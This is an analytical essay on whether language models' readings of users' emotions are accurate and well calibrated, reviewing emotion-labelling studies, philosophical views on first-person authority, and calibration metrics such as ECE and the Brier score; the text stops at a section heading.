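# Calibrated uncertainty when language models infer a user's emotional state

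## What a claim about someone's feelings says, and what could make it true

Language models often tell users what they feel. A user describes a quarrel or a bad week in a few lines, and the reply opens with "You're clearly exhausted" or "What you need right now is rest". A reading is an inference of this kind about what a user feels or needs. A model can also make a reading without stating it, for instance by switching to a soothing tone or adding the number of a crisis line. The evidence is usually thin, and the user may believe what the model says about them.

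A model's confidence in its readings of users' feelings should be calibrated, meaning that it should match how often those readings are right. If a model holds a hundred readings at 70% confidence, about 70 of them should be correct. Applying this standard requires knowing what makes a reading correct.

Suppose a user types, "My sister got the job I applied for. Good for her." The user may be glad for their sister and a little sorry for themselves. "Good for her" may be sarcastic, out of envy or an old family grievance. The user may have applied half-heartedly and feel relieved, or may be worried about the rent and hardly thinking about their sister. They may feel two of these things at once, or not yet know what they feel. Their tone of voice would rule out most of these readings if they said this aloud. The text leaves them all possible, so a model that answers "It's okay to be jealous"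 is assuming one of them.

### What the claim is about

"You sound disappointed" could mean several different things, and different evidence bears on each:

- The text expresses disappointment. This is a claim about words and how a competent reader would take them. On its face "Good for her" expresses approval, whoever typed it and whatever they felt.
- The writer felt disappointed. This is about a person at a particular time, and it can be true when the text shows no trace of it.
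- Readers think the writer felt disappointed. A survey would settle this one.
- The writer needs something, such as comfort or help with the next application.
- The writer has a condition such as depression. Clinicians diagnose depression from a pattern of symptoms that lasts for weeks and gets in the way of ordinary life. Two sentences about a job cannot establish such a pattern or rule it out.

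Research on emotion in text does not always distinguish what a writer felt from what readers think the writer felt. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum et al., 2025) describes a large competition in "emotion recognition" whose target was the emotion "most people believe the speaker might have felt". That is a claim about readers, although the task's name suggests a claim about the speaker. An observer label is the emotion that someone else, human or machine, assigns to a text, and an author label is the emotion that the writer reports for it.

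Even an author label may fall somewhere between what the text expresses and what the writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected author labels by asking social media users to select the emotions they believed their own posts expressed. Someone who felt envy and wrote "Good for her" to hide it could honestly leave envy unselected.

A claim about what someone needs goes further than a claim about what they feel. Even if the writer is disappointed, they might want comfort, a second pair of eyes on their CV, advice on what to text the sister, or a brief acknowledgement before they change the subject. If a model assigns a 70% probability to disappointment, and a 60% probability to a disappointed person in this position wanting comfort, the probability that the writer is disappointed and wants comfort is only 42%. A claim about needs also involves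 a value judgement, because what someone needs depends partly on what would do them good. The writer, a friend and a therapist could agree about the feeling and still disagree about that. Some offers would be useful even if the guess about the feeling were wrong. For example, help with the next application would suit a writer who is disappointed, envious or short of money.

### Vocabularies for feeling

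Researchers need a set of emotion labels before they can score a reading of someone's feelings, and those labels limit what the reading can get right. Much machine emotion recognition uses a short, fixed list. In *Labels and Emotions*, Campolo traces this practice to the psychologist Paul Ekman. In a 1969 study, Ekman's team chose photographs of posed faces from a pool of 3,000 and asked people in several countries to match each face with one of six labels: happiness, surprise, fear, anger, disgust-contempt and sadness. Agreement was high in the United States, Brazil and Japan and lower in Papua New Guinea, and the team took the result as evidence for a small set of emotions common to all cultures. Critics objected that people could not answer with a word that was not on the list. The format still suited machine learning, because it supplied the set of labels that a model needs to learn from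 labelled examples.

Other datasets allow several emotions at once. For the competition that Muhammad and colleagues ran, annotators marked every emotion that applied and rated its intensity from 0 to 3, across more than 100,000 texts in over 30 languages. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators mark it and the average rating is above 0.5, so a label can hide considerable disagreement. Suppose five annotators read the sister message, two rate its sadness at 2 and the other three see none. The average is 0.8, so the dataset would record sadness even though most annotators saw none.

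Li and colleagues used a longer list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". It has separate entries for disappointment, sadness, grief and relief, but none for envy or jealousy, which many readers would probably suspect first in the sister message.

A claim about someone's feelings can use scales instead of emotion words. The usual two are valence, how pleasant the feeling is, and arousal, how stirred up the person is. Disappointment and resignation are close together on these scales, since both are unpleasant and fairly low in arousal. A model will be right about a rough position on the two scales more often than about a word, but the position tells the user less. Barrett and Lida point out in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields* that every thought and memory also has some valence and arousal, so the two scales alone cannot explain what makes an experience an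 emotion.

A label distribution preserves disagreement by recording the share of observers who choose each emotion, whereas a majority vote keeps only the winner. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, gives an example in which two of five annotators choose "confused", two choose "disappointed" and one chooses "neutral". A vote has to break the tie and discard the other labels. The distribution keeps all three, at 40%, 40% and 20%, but five people are too few to show whether a thousand readers would split the same way or lean heavily towards one emotion.

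Small panels also make a text look clearer, on average, than it is. Inoshita shows this using Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions. For example, the Gini–Simpson index measures spread as one minus the sum of the squared shares of readers choosing each emotion. If a text divides the whole population evenly between two emotions, the index is 0.5. Panels of five give an average of 0.4, and a single reader always gives 0. Part of the apparent clarity of emotion datasets may therefore come from how few people labelled each text.

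### Three candidates for the truth

When users ask whether a model understood them, they are usually asking whether its claim about what they felt is true. Three things could make that claim true: the user's own report, the consensus of observers, or some fact about the user that neither settles.

Consensus among readers is easy to collect, and it is the natural standard for what a text expresses, because what words conventionally express depends on how readers take them. It is a weak standard for what the writer feels. Everyone who reads "Good for her" may hear sarcasm, even if the writer meant it warmly. Li and colleagues compared author labels with observer labels and found that the two often didn't match.

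The case for trusting the writer's report rests on what philosophers call first-person authority. *Partial First-Person Authority* (Andreotta, 2023) divides it into two parts: people know their own mental states in a way that nobody else does, and what they say about those states is more likely to be true than what others say. The writer of the sister message remembers how much they wanted the job, knows what happened between them and their sister last year and can feel the tightness in their own chest, while a reader has only the message's two sentences.

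But Andreotta argues that this authority is only partial for emotions. People have direct access to their sensations and beliefs, but they have to interpret these to identify an emotion, and they can do so wrongly. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once took her flushed face and fluttering stomach on a date for attraction, when she was coming down with flu. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel could not detect the anger about the dishes that his wife saw in him, but he conceded that she could read his face better than he could introspect. Andreotta also imagines a man who is jealous of a colleague's promotion and realizes it only when his co-workers point to his behavior, which implies that he was jealous before he recognized it.

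The laboratory evidence for such errors is weaker than the anecdotes. In a famous 1962 experiment, people injected with adrenaline described the effect as euphoria in happy company and as anger in angry company, but researchers have had trouble replicating the experiment, as Andreotta acknowledges.

The anecdotes don't help a language model much either. The observers who judged someone's feelings better than that person did had a lot of evidence. One could see a spouse's face across the kitchen, and co-workers had seen how someone's conduct changed after a promotion. A model with only two typed sentences has no such evidence, though one with months of a user's conversations in memory is somewhat closer to the co-workers' position.

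Self-reports can also fail because some people have alexithymia, a marked difficulty in identifying and describing their own feelings. *Exploring the autism and functional neurological disorder association* discusses alexithymia together with interoception, the brain's modelling of the body's internal state, and notes that both have drawn attention in autism research. Someone with alexithymia may not be able to give a useful answer to "How do you feel about it?", but that does not make a stranger's guess any better.

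Mixed feelings are another difficulty, because a writer who is both glad and hurt may truthfully report only the gladness. Reports also change. Someone who says "I'm fine about it" on Monday may say on Thursday that they were furious. The later report may be more honest, or it may have been influenced by something their sister said on Wednesday.

A workable standard is the report the writer would give with time to reflect. A misreading is then one that the writer, after reflection, would reject as a description of what they felt. This standard favours the writer's view without treating the writer as infallible, but if the writer is envious and will never admit it, a true statement about the envy counts as a misreading.

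### When the name is part of the feeling

Barrett's own work raises the deeper problem that there may be no pre-existing fact for the report to match. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain makes an emotion by categorising signals from the body and the surroundings with concepts learned from experience and culture. The same ache in the stomach can become anxiety in a doctor's waiting room and hunger in a restaurant. Barrett and Lida insist that emotions are real, but only in relation to a brain that categorises. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether an outsider has "recognised" an emotion that already existed. Andreotta quotes Barrett as writing that accuracy here "has no scientific meaning", only a social one, such as whether two people agree.

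If that is right, a model's interpretation can help bring about the feeling it describes. A user who hasn't yet decided what they feel about their sister's job reads "You're jealous, and that's okay" and comes to see the tightness in their chest as jealousy. If they later agree that they were jealous, their agreement is poor evidence that the model was right to begin with.

There is little direct evidence that a word supplied by somebody else can turn disappointment into jealousy. In *Subjective responses to emotional stimuli during labeling, reappraisal, and distraction* (2011), people who put their feelings into words while looking at unpleasant pictures reported less distress than people who only looked. Naming a feeling can therefore change how strong it is, but it doesn't follow that someone else's label can change which feeling it is.

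Andreotta accepts that people give meaning to their sensations but objects that pure construction leaves no room for self-deception. If Barrett's own interpretation had settled the matter, she would have been truly attracted to her date until she realized she had the flu. Barrett's main scientific rivals hold that emotions such as anger and fear are distinct types with a biological basis, so on their view there is a definite fact about what a person feels. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) call the two theories irreconcilable and say that they need different methods of evaluation.

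This dispute matters less for language models than one might expect, because either side could accept a user's considered report as the best evidence about what that user feels. They would disagree about whether the report is evidence of some further fact. The practical lesson from Barrett is that a report someone gives before a model has suggested a word for the feeling is better evidence than one they give afterwards.

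### Being right and having the last word

What a confidence figure means depends on the standard used to judge it. A model can be well calibrated against observers' labels but badly overconfident about what writers felt. In *The Machine Is Certain* (2026), Ryan Kim, a researcher on emotion AI, imagines a system that reads the message "Fine. It is what it is" and returns "Sadness: 97%". That may be a fair estimate of how people would label the message from the available options, but the writer could still be relieved, humiliated, worn out or holding back anger.

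Kim's larger point is that people have a right to remain the final interpreters of their own emotions, even when a system is right about them. He calls this "affective sovereignty". In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* (2026), he traces the idea to a job candidate whom an automated system scored as low in enthusiasm in a video interview. She had been nervous, and in her culture restraint is a mark of respect, but she could not contest the score.

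Kim's technical proposal adds two penalties to the usual one for wrong predictions, one for contradicting what users say about themselves and one for manipulating them. Under these penalties, a system that is unsure often does best to ask. In his simulations, the rate at which the system contradicted users' own reports fell from 32.4% to 14.1%, and it handed roughly 70% of decisions back to the user. Because the users were simulated, these results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not whether real people would tolerate being asked so often.

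Kim grants that people misunderstand themselves but argues that accuracy does not create authority. People could reasonably rely on a system that predicted some class of feelings almost perfectly, and it might earn the right to raise a concern, but it would not have the authority to decide what the feeling was. Prégent (2026) goes further, arguing that in some contexts greater accuracy is a reason for restraint, because certain social goods depend on people being able to choose what they express. For example, if the writer of the sister message is envious and types "Good for her" to try to rise above the envy, a reply that correctly names the envy undoes that effort.

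Inoshita tries to strengthen the case for Kim's idea by deriving it from the limits of measurement. Asking more readers does not remove all disagreement among them. Nobody should treat an instrument as the authority on a quantity it cannot resolve, just as a scale marked in grams cannot settle a difference of half a gram. The person who has the context therefore gets the final say.

The derivation has a gap. Asking more readers measures their disagreement more precisely, so it is out of reach only for the small panels that most projects can afford. The disagreement is also among observers, who may split evenly over the sister message even though its writer feels one clear emotion and could name it if asked. Kim would rather not base the right on measured ambiguity, since the right would then shrink whenever readers happened to agree.

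An objection to both versions follows from Barrett's theory. If there is no fixed inner fact about what someone feels, the person has no privileged view of it, so it is unclear why their word should be final. Inoshita replies that the person's authority is procedural. On this view, they have the final word because they know the context and have to answer for the interpretation, whether or not they are the best witness. That seems good enough for the sister message, since little is at stake apart from how the writer understands themselves.

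The reply is weaker when the person's account may be part of the problem. Someone who has barely slept for a week may write that they have never felt better, and someone who has just described a plan to end their life may add that they are fine. Kim allows limited intervention under strict conditions, which is sensible, but it means that the right covers less than the word "sovereignty" suggests. The model may still act on a description that the user has rejected. The objection does not overturn the rule about descriptions, though. If the user answers "No, I really am pleased for her", the model should stop telling them otherwise, even where it has reason to stay alert.

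## How accurately models and people read feelings from text

Models and people both do badly at judging a writer's feelings from text when researchers check their answers against what the writer reported. On tests with an official answer key, models get about four in five answers right and beat most people. The results differ depending on who decided the right answer and whether the test was about a real person or a typical one.

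### Models and strangers against the writers

Li and colleagues recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded 729 of their own posts from the past year and marked the emotions in each. Six other people and five models then judged each post against the same 28 emotion labels. Three of the six people shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the writer on at least two of these. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the readers saw screenshots of the posts. Only 44% of the posts were text alone and the rest included images, so readers often had more information than a chatbot gets from a few typed lines.

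The study scores readers with F1 and Cohen's kappa. Suppose writers mark disappointment in 10 of 100 posts, and a reader also marks it in 10, but only 4 of those are posts the writers marked. Precision is the share of the reader's marks that match the writers', here 4 in 10. Recall is the share of the writers' marks that the reader finds, also 4 in 10. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low, and here it is 0.40. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the emotions, so a rare emotion like grief counts as much as a common one like joy.

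The same reader looks much better on plain agreement, matching the writers on 88 of the 100 posts, mostly because both leave disappointment unmarked in 84. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A reader who placed 10 marks at random would agree with the writers on about 82 posts. This reader agrees on 6 more, out of a possible 18, which gives a kappa of 0.33.

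Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each of three groups: models, people who resembled the writer and people who didn't. Macro F1 was 0.40 for the models, 0.32 for the people who resembled the writer and 0.28 for those who didn't. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

The models' lead came almost entirely from recall, which was 0.50 for them and 0.29 and 0.24 for the two groups of people. Precision, the share of named emotions that the writers had marked, averaged 0.38 across the emotions for both the models and similar people, and 0.36 for dissimilar people. The models found more of the writers' emotions by naming more emotions, and each guess was no more likely to be right than a similar person's. Precision matters more to a user who reads "You're clearly exhausted", because it measures how often a stated reading is correct.

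Voting may also explain some of the gap in recall. With three voters and 28 labels, a vote drops any emotion that only one person notices. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, so they would lose fewer labels to voting. Recall for individual people averaged 0.39 in the similar group and 0.35 in the dissimilar group, well above the recall of their combined votes, though the study calculates the two averages differently.

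People who resembled the writer matched or outperformed the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. Grief and sadness come up often when people talk about their troubles, so the models' overall lead may not hold in those conversations. Every group did badly on realization, relief and "neutral". Giving the models the writer's age, gender and race raised their F1 by a statistically detectable amount, but the median stayed at 0.4.

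### Guessing the writer's own word

Writers often name their feelings in the text, which gives researchers an author label without a survey. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which the writer used a phrase such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word. The dataset, EXPRESS, covers 251 emotion words, and its posts average 259 words. The researchers hid the emotion word and asked 14 models to supply it. In one post, where the hidden word is "afraid", the writer has won a part in a film and worries that the director doesn't know they can't act.

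Without worked examples, no model found the exact word more than 32% of the time. RoBERTa, a small 2019 model that specialises in filling blanks, did best, and GPT-4o came close at 31%. Showing GPT-4o four similar posts with their answers raised its score to 36%. Asking models to reason step by step made most of them worse. If a model as small as RoBERTa can match GPT-4o, much of the task is probably knowing which words people tend to write after "I feel", which requires little understanding of the particular writer.

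Exact matching counts "grateful" as wrong when the writer put "thankful", although few writers would reject it, so many of these errors are not misreadings. Shu and colleagues also compared the words by their emotional profiles, which have ten entries recording whether people associate a word with each of eight basic emotions and with positive or negative sentiment. "Angry" and "furious" have the same profile, so either counts as a match for the other. GPT-4o matched the whole profile 39% of the time, or 44% with examples. This measure is also strict, because a single mismatched entry counts as a failure. Scored entry by entry, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.71, against 0.32 for random profiles. It usually identified the general character of the feeling but got some part of it wrong.

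Models overused "anxious", "frustrated" and "overwhelmed" where writers had chosen words like "restless", "disheartened" or "irritated". They also understated strong feelings, using "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified".

Three experts on emotion then read 213 posts in which GPT-4o's word and the writer's word had different profiles, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word in 97 posts and the writer's in 89. They accepted both in 5, and in the other 22 all three experts answered differently. Some writers may have picked their words loosely and might have accepted the model's alternative, but nobody asked them. Either way, a reading can seem right to a trained observer and still differ from what the writer said they felt. An onlooker's belief that a chatbot's reading is right is therefore very little evidence that it is.

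### Newer models

Most of the models in these two studies are from 2024 or earlier. *Quantifying the Affective Gap* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that were available in April 2026. Each model chose one of 13 labels for each of 1,000 sentences, with no examples to learn from. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 39.9% right, GPT-5.4 got 38.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 38.0%. Random guessing would get about 8%. The differences between the models were too small to rule out chance.

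Their macro F1 scores were further apart, at 0.363 for Gemini, 0.291 for GPT-5.4 and 0.159 for Claude. A model can have high accuracy by getting common labels right while missing most rare ones, but macro F1 penalises that. All three models did well on sarcasm and desire but failed on love, confusion and shame.

The labels came with a public dataset of 131,306 sentences. The scores therefore measure how often the models agree with those labels, and are weak evidence of how often they would be right about a writer's feelings. Obiuwevwi and colleagues suggest that the three models have converged on a shared ceiling. The models themselves could be the limit, but unreliable labels, or sentences that fit several labels equally well, would produce the same pattern. The 39.9% and the 0.40 that Li and colleagues found come from different tasks and measures, so comparing them can't show whether models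 have improved.

Models' internal representations offer a partial explanation for the trouble with fine distinctions. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, studied seven models using GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that observers labeled with the same 28 categories Li and colleagues used. When they grouped the models' representations of the comments by similarity, without using the labels, the clearest split was into two groups that largely separated positive from negative emotion. Simple classifiers trained on the same representations could still recover much of the finer detail. The models had evidently picked up some of the difference between, for example, annoyance and disappointment, but it was much less prominent than the difference between pleasant and unpleasant.

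*Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) found that general-purpose models predicted arousal poorly, but that two Mistral models improved greatly after training on the task. The paper also scores how well models recognise that an emotion is absent, which few tests do, and the trained models were better at this for nearly all emotions. A chatbot needs this ability when a user mentions a cancelled train and only wants to know when the next one leaves.

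### The tests on which models beat people

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six models on five published tests: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Copilot 365 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies.

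Only two of the five tests cover what somebody feels. The other three cover what a person should think or do about an emotion, such as how to treat a colleague who is crying ten minutes before a meeting. On the two tests about feelings, the models scored 78% and 85% and people scored 60% and 67%. The models' lead of 18 points on each is large but smaller than the overall gap of 25 points.

The questions for several tests are available online, so the models may have seen them in training. That probably isn't the main reason for their scores, because their highest average, 86%, was on a test whose questions are copyrighted and less widely available.

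The way these tests define a correct answer matters more. In one question, roughly, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor is leaving, and the model has to choose whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The expected answer is presumably relief. The test takes its answers from appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how a person judges an event, for instance as good or bad for their goals. A model's answer counts as correct if it agrees with the theory. Alfonso is fictional, so there is no report of what he actually felt, such as guilt about having complained, to check the answer against. The other test about feelings uses longer stories, with more clues than users usually give when they write to a chatbot about, say, their sister's new job. In one story, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. She wants to sing and dance, her heart beats faster and she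 wishes the moment would last forever.

*Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reports that ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard both scored 97 on a test of emotional awareness on which French men average 56 and French women 59. This earlier result has the same limitation, because the test's questions are also about invented characters.

Even with invented stories, models have trouble telling similar feelings apart. *Emotionally Aligned?*, by Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, compared models with 106 people who read the same 11 stories. For basic emotions such as joy, fear and sadness, the models' intensity ratings accounted for 60% to 68% of the variation in people's ratings. GPT-4o did about as well, at 61%, when it rated the intensity of anxiety, despair, irritation and rage. But when it had to choose one of those four words for each story, its choices accounted for none of the variation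 in people's choices. Only four stories targeted these emotions, so the figures are rough.

### What people usually feel and what this person feels

A model that does well on these tests can identify what people usually feel in a situation, but interpreting a user's message means inferring what one person felt. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) distinguishes generalisations, such as that most people are sad when someone close to them dies, from knowledge of an individual, such as how a particular co-worker feels about overtime. Someone can know many such generalisations without knowing anything about the individual.

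Suppose 100 people lose a job to their sister and type "My sister got the job I applied for. Good for her." Of these, 45 are mainly disappointed, 25 are envious, 20 are glad and 10 are relieved. A model that has learned these proportions exactly, and has no other information, does best by answering "disappointed" every time, which is right for 45 of them. On an emotional intelligence test with the same scenario, that answer would probably get full marks. The same model can therefore score very well on Schlegel's tests and badly against writers' own reports, without any error in what it has learned about emotions. To get more than 45 right, it would need information that distinguishes these people, such as that one of them had applied half-heartedly.

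General knowledge still helps, sometimes more than researchers expect. Hodges and Kezer showed 326 White American students filmed interviews with nine men from the Middle East and asked them to infer the men's thoughts. Students who relied on stereotypes did better, contrary to the researchers' prediction, perhaps because the stereotypes were less negative than the researchers had assumed. An earlier study of new mothers also found that stereotypes helped, because many of the mothers did fit the stereotype of being tired and in love with their babies.

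A reader who relies on what people typically feel makes the same mistake about everyone who feels differently. If a new mother feels nothing for her baby, everyone who relies on the stereotype would assume she loves the baby, and a wrong reading may matter most for her. Misreading her would barely change an average score across many users.

### How well people read each other

People are the natural comparison for models, and psychologists were measuring how well people read each other long before chatbots existed. The best-known work is by William Ickes on empathic accuracy, which he defines as the ability to "accurately infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy*).

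In Ickes's method, researchers film a conversation and show the recording to one of the people in it. That person stops the tape wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Someone else, either their partner in the conversation or a stranger, watches the same recording and guesses what they wrote at each of those points. Judges give each guess 0 points if its meaning differs from what the person wrote, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same. Accuracy is thus measured against the person's own report, a standard that *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* treats as more or less unavoidable.

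Empathic accuracy scores are low. In a 2011 Meet Innovators interview, *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?*, Ickes puts average accuracy at about 20% for strangers who have just met and 30% for close friends, with married couples about level with friends. People who know only the general theme of a conversation, and fill in the rest from stereotypes, score about 5%. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men averaged 20% when inferring their partners' thoughts, about the same as Ickes's figure for strangers.

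*Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007) tested how well 197 participants could infer students' feelings, using short clips of the students arguing about which films had been most influential. Participants averaged 6.87 points out of 32, or 21%. For one student who had written "BORED!", a guess of "uninterested and feeling bored and uncomfortable" earned the full two points, "calm, just listening" earned one, and a guess that the student was interested earned none.

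These percentages aren't comparable with the F1 scores for models, because Ickes's participants have to state in their own words what another person was thinking or feeling at a given moment, which is harder than marking emotions on a list. His work does show that people who can see and hear each other still miss most of what the other person reports.

Losing the face and voice may reduce accuracy less than people tend to assume. Hall and Schmid Mast gave some participants the full video and others only the audio, a transcript or the silent video. Words contributed most to accuracy, then tone of voice, then visible cues. People who read the transcript did worse than those who heard the voices, but better than those who watched in silence. A typed message therefore keeps the most useful source of information, though speakers choose their words knowing that their voice will carry some of the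 meaning, which a transcript loses.

The results are more encouraging for messages between people who know each other. *I get u* reports two studies in which senders and receivers rated how positive or negative their messages were, one of informal texts with 347 participants and one of work and study emails with 361. Receivers generally interpreted the tone correctly. But tone is a much coarser target than a named emotion, and the receivers had a history with the sender that a chatbot often lacks.

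People also misjudge how strong a feeling is. Genzer, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception*, report a survey and seven studies with 2,866 participants in all. The 403 people surveyed thought they judged the intensity of others' emotions fairly well but that others underestimated theirs. The seven studies mostly found instead that people overestimate the intensity of others' emotions, especially negative ones.

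In one of the studies, which used only text, nine people wrote short accounts of memories and rated how strongly they had felt each of ten emotions, on a scale from 1 to 7. Another 201 people each read 20 of the accounts and rated the writers' emotions. The readers overestimated negative emotions by about 0.4 points on average but showed no clear bias for positive ones. Nine writers is a small sample, but strangers who watched videos or talked online also overestimated negative emotions.

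The exaggeration seems to be specific to judging someone else, rather than a tendency to choose high numbers whenever a story is emotional. Genzer and colleagues tested this by having listeners in another study rate their own feelings about a stranger's story. These ratings were about as high as the storytellers' ratings of their own feelings. However, the storytellers may have played down their distress, in which case some of the apparent overestimation would be accurate. Genzer and colleagues concede this but doubt that it explains a pattern that appeared in so many settings.

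The bias is weaker between people who are close. It was small among couples with a new baby and not statistically significant in a second group of couples. *Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions* describes the wider evidence on couples as mixed. *Love Lost in Translation* found that people slightly underestimated their partners' positive emotions.

Genzer and colleagues explain the bias by arguing that missing someone's distress is usually worse than overestimating it. This reasoning applies even more strongly to detecting acute distress. Overestimating may also have social benefits. Listeners who overestimated a stranger's feelings reported more empathy a few days later, and people were more satisfied with partners who slightly overestimated their negative emotions than with partners who underestimated them. Both findings are correlational, and large overestimates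 were associated with lower satisfaction.

It isn't clear that models share people's bias toward overestimating feelings. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and other models tended to weaken strong feelings, whereas Hota and colleagues found that LLaMA 3.2 exaggerated shame and sadness. A chatbot that responds to a minor setback with "That must be devastating" is making the same mistake as people, but these results don't show how common that is.

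### What makes a message hard to read

Li and colleagues found that readers did best when the writer used words closely tied to the emotion, such as "happy" for joy or "thank you" for gratitude. Readers did badly when the words gave few clues. One writer introduced a pet dove by name and breed, added a smiley, and marked the post with love, excitement and optimism. Readers also did badly on posts with emotional language that the writer had marked as neutral, much as someone might type "I'm dying" about a slow queue. They struggled with mixed feelings too, such as frustration beneath gratitude, or anger at someone the writer cares about.

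Sarcasm reverses the apparent meaning of a sentence. Li and colleagues give the example "I love morning classes", which could express real pleasure or annoyance. The three models Obiuwevwi and colleagues tested were good at labelling sentences as sarcastic, so obvious sarcasm may no longer be a great obstacle. But recognising sarcasm only rules out the literal meaning. A student who says this sarcastically may be angry, tired or just repeating a joke that everyone in the class makes. "Good for her" is even harder to interpret, because nothing in the sentence shows whether it is sarcastic.

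No general rule can correct for understatement. Two users might each write that they have had "a bit of a rough week" when one has had a cold and the other, who never complains, has lost a parent. A model that takes the phrase at face value will underestimate the second user's distress, while one that adjusts for understatement will overestimate the first user's. To tell them apart, the model would need to know how each user usually talks.

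How people talk about feelings also depends on where they come from. Schlegel and colleagues used tests from Australia and Switzerland, and they warn that an answer that is correct in a Western setting may be wrong elsewhere. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tested models on material that provokes different emotions in different cultures, and found that models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had biases that varied by emotion. Li and colleagues found that even within the United States, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race were slightly better at reading the writer's feelings. Giving their models the same demographic information helped little, which suggests that the readers' advantage comes from something that demographic labels don't convey.

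Readers often misjudge a feeling because they lack the earlier conversation. Many of the posts that readers got wrong in Li and colleagues' study came from Reddit discussions, shown without the earlier comments. More context didn't help GPT-4o, though, when Shu and colleagues gave it the whole of 1,000 long posts instead of extracts. The average text grew from 353 to 1,353 words, and the share of exact matches went from 34.8% to 34.6%. The extracts already contained the text around the hidden word, so the extra thousand words may have added little about that feeling.

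A model could learn more about a user's feelings from a long conversation than from a long post, because the user can correct a wrong reading and the model can learn how this person talks. Schlegel and colleagues point out that most studies use answers to single prompts, so there is little evidence on whether models do this. Ickes's figures give some idea of how much it might help, since years of shared history raise close friends' accuracy to about 30%, compared with 20% for strangers.

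## What calibration means here, and how confident models are

A model that names the right feeling 40% of the time can still be useful if it expresses about 40% confidence, because the user then knows to treat its answer as a guess. The same answers would mislead the user if the model expressed 90% confidence. Several studies from 2026 measure how confident models are when they label emotions, and most find that confidence matches accuracy poorly. However, the studies nearly always judge accuracy by other readers' labels rather than the writers' own, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers measure confidence.

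### Scoring confidence

Calibration is a property of a set of readings. One wrong reading held at 90% shows nothing, since a calibrated model should get one in ten of these wrong. In symbols, the chance that a reading held at any confidence q is correct should be q:

P(correct | confidence = q) = q

Few datasets contain many readings at exactly 73%, so researchers sort readings into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

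ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the number of readings, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are that bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model labels 100 messages "sad", each with 90% confidence. Observers agree with the label on 85 of them, but the people who wrote the messages agree on only 60. All 100 readings fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.05 against observers and 0.30 against writers. No adjustment to the model's confidence would fix both errors. Lowering it to 60% would match the writers' reports but leave the model 25 points underconfident about the observers' labels.

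ECE doesn't show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, which is average confidence minus average accuracy. A model can have zero overconfidence and still have a large ECE. For example, if a model gives 50 readings 90% confidence and another 50 readings 50% confidence, and 35 in each group are correct, its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its overconfidence is zero. Its ECE is 0.20 because its confidence is off by 20 points in each group, too high in the first and too low in the second.

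The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence cᵢ in each reading and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 if the reading is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. For the 100 messages, each correct reading adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. The average score is 0.13 against observers and 0.33 against writers.

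Unlike ECE, the Brier score improves when a model tells cases apart. Of the 100 people who lost a job to their sister, 45 are mainly disappointed. A model that gives every one of them a 45% chance of being mainly disappointed has an ECE of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. Its Brier score is about 0.25. Suppose another model gives 50 of them an 80% chance and the other 50 a 10% chance, and 40 of the first group and 5 of the second are mainly disappointed. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is better, at about 0.13.

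This matters when interpreting large improvements in ECE. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, applied standard statistical corrections to models' confidence and often cut the ECE from above 0.40 to below 0.03. Most of the corrections worked largely by moving every confidence figure close to the model's overall accuracy. The corrected figures were right on average but gave little indication of which answers to believe.

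### When readers disagree about the answer

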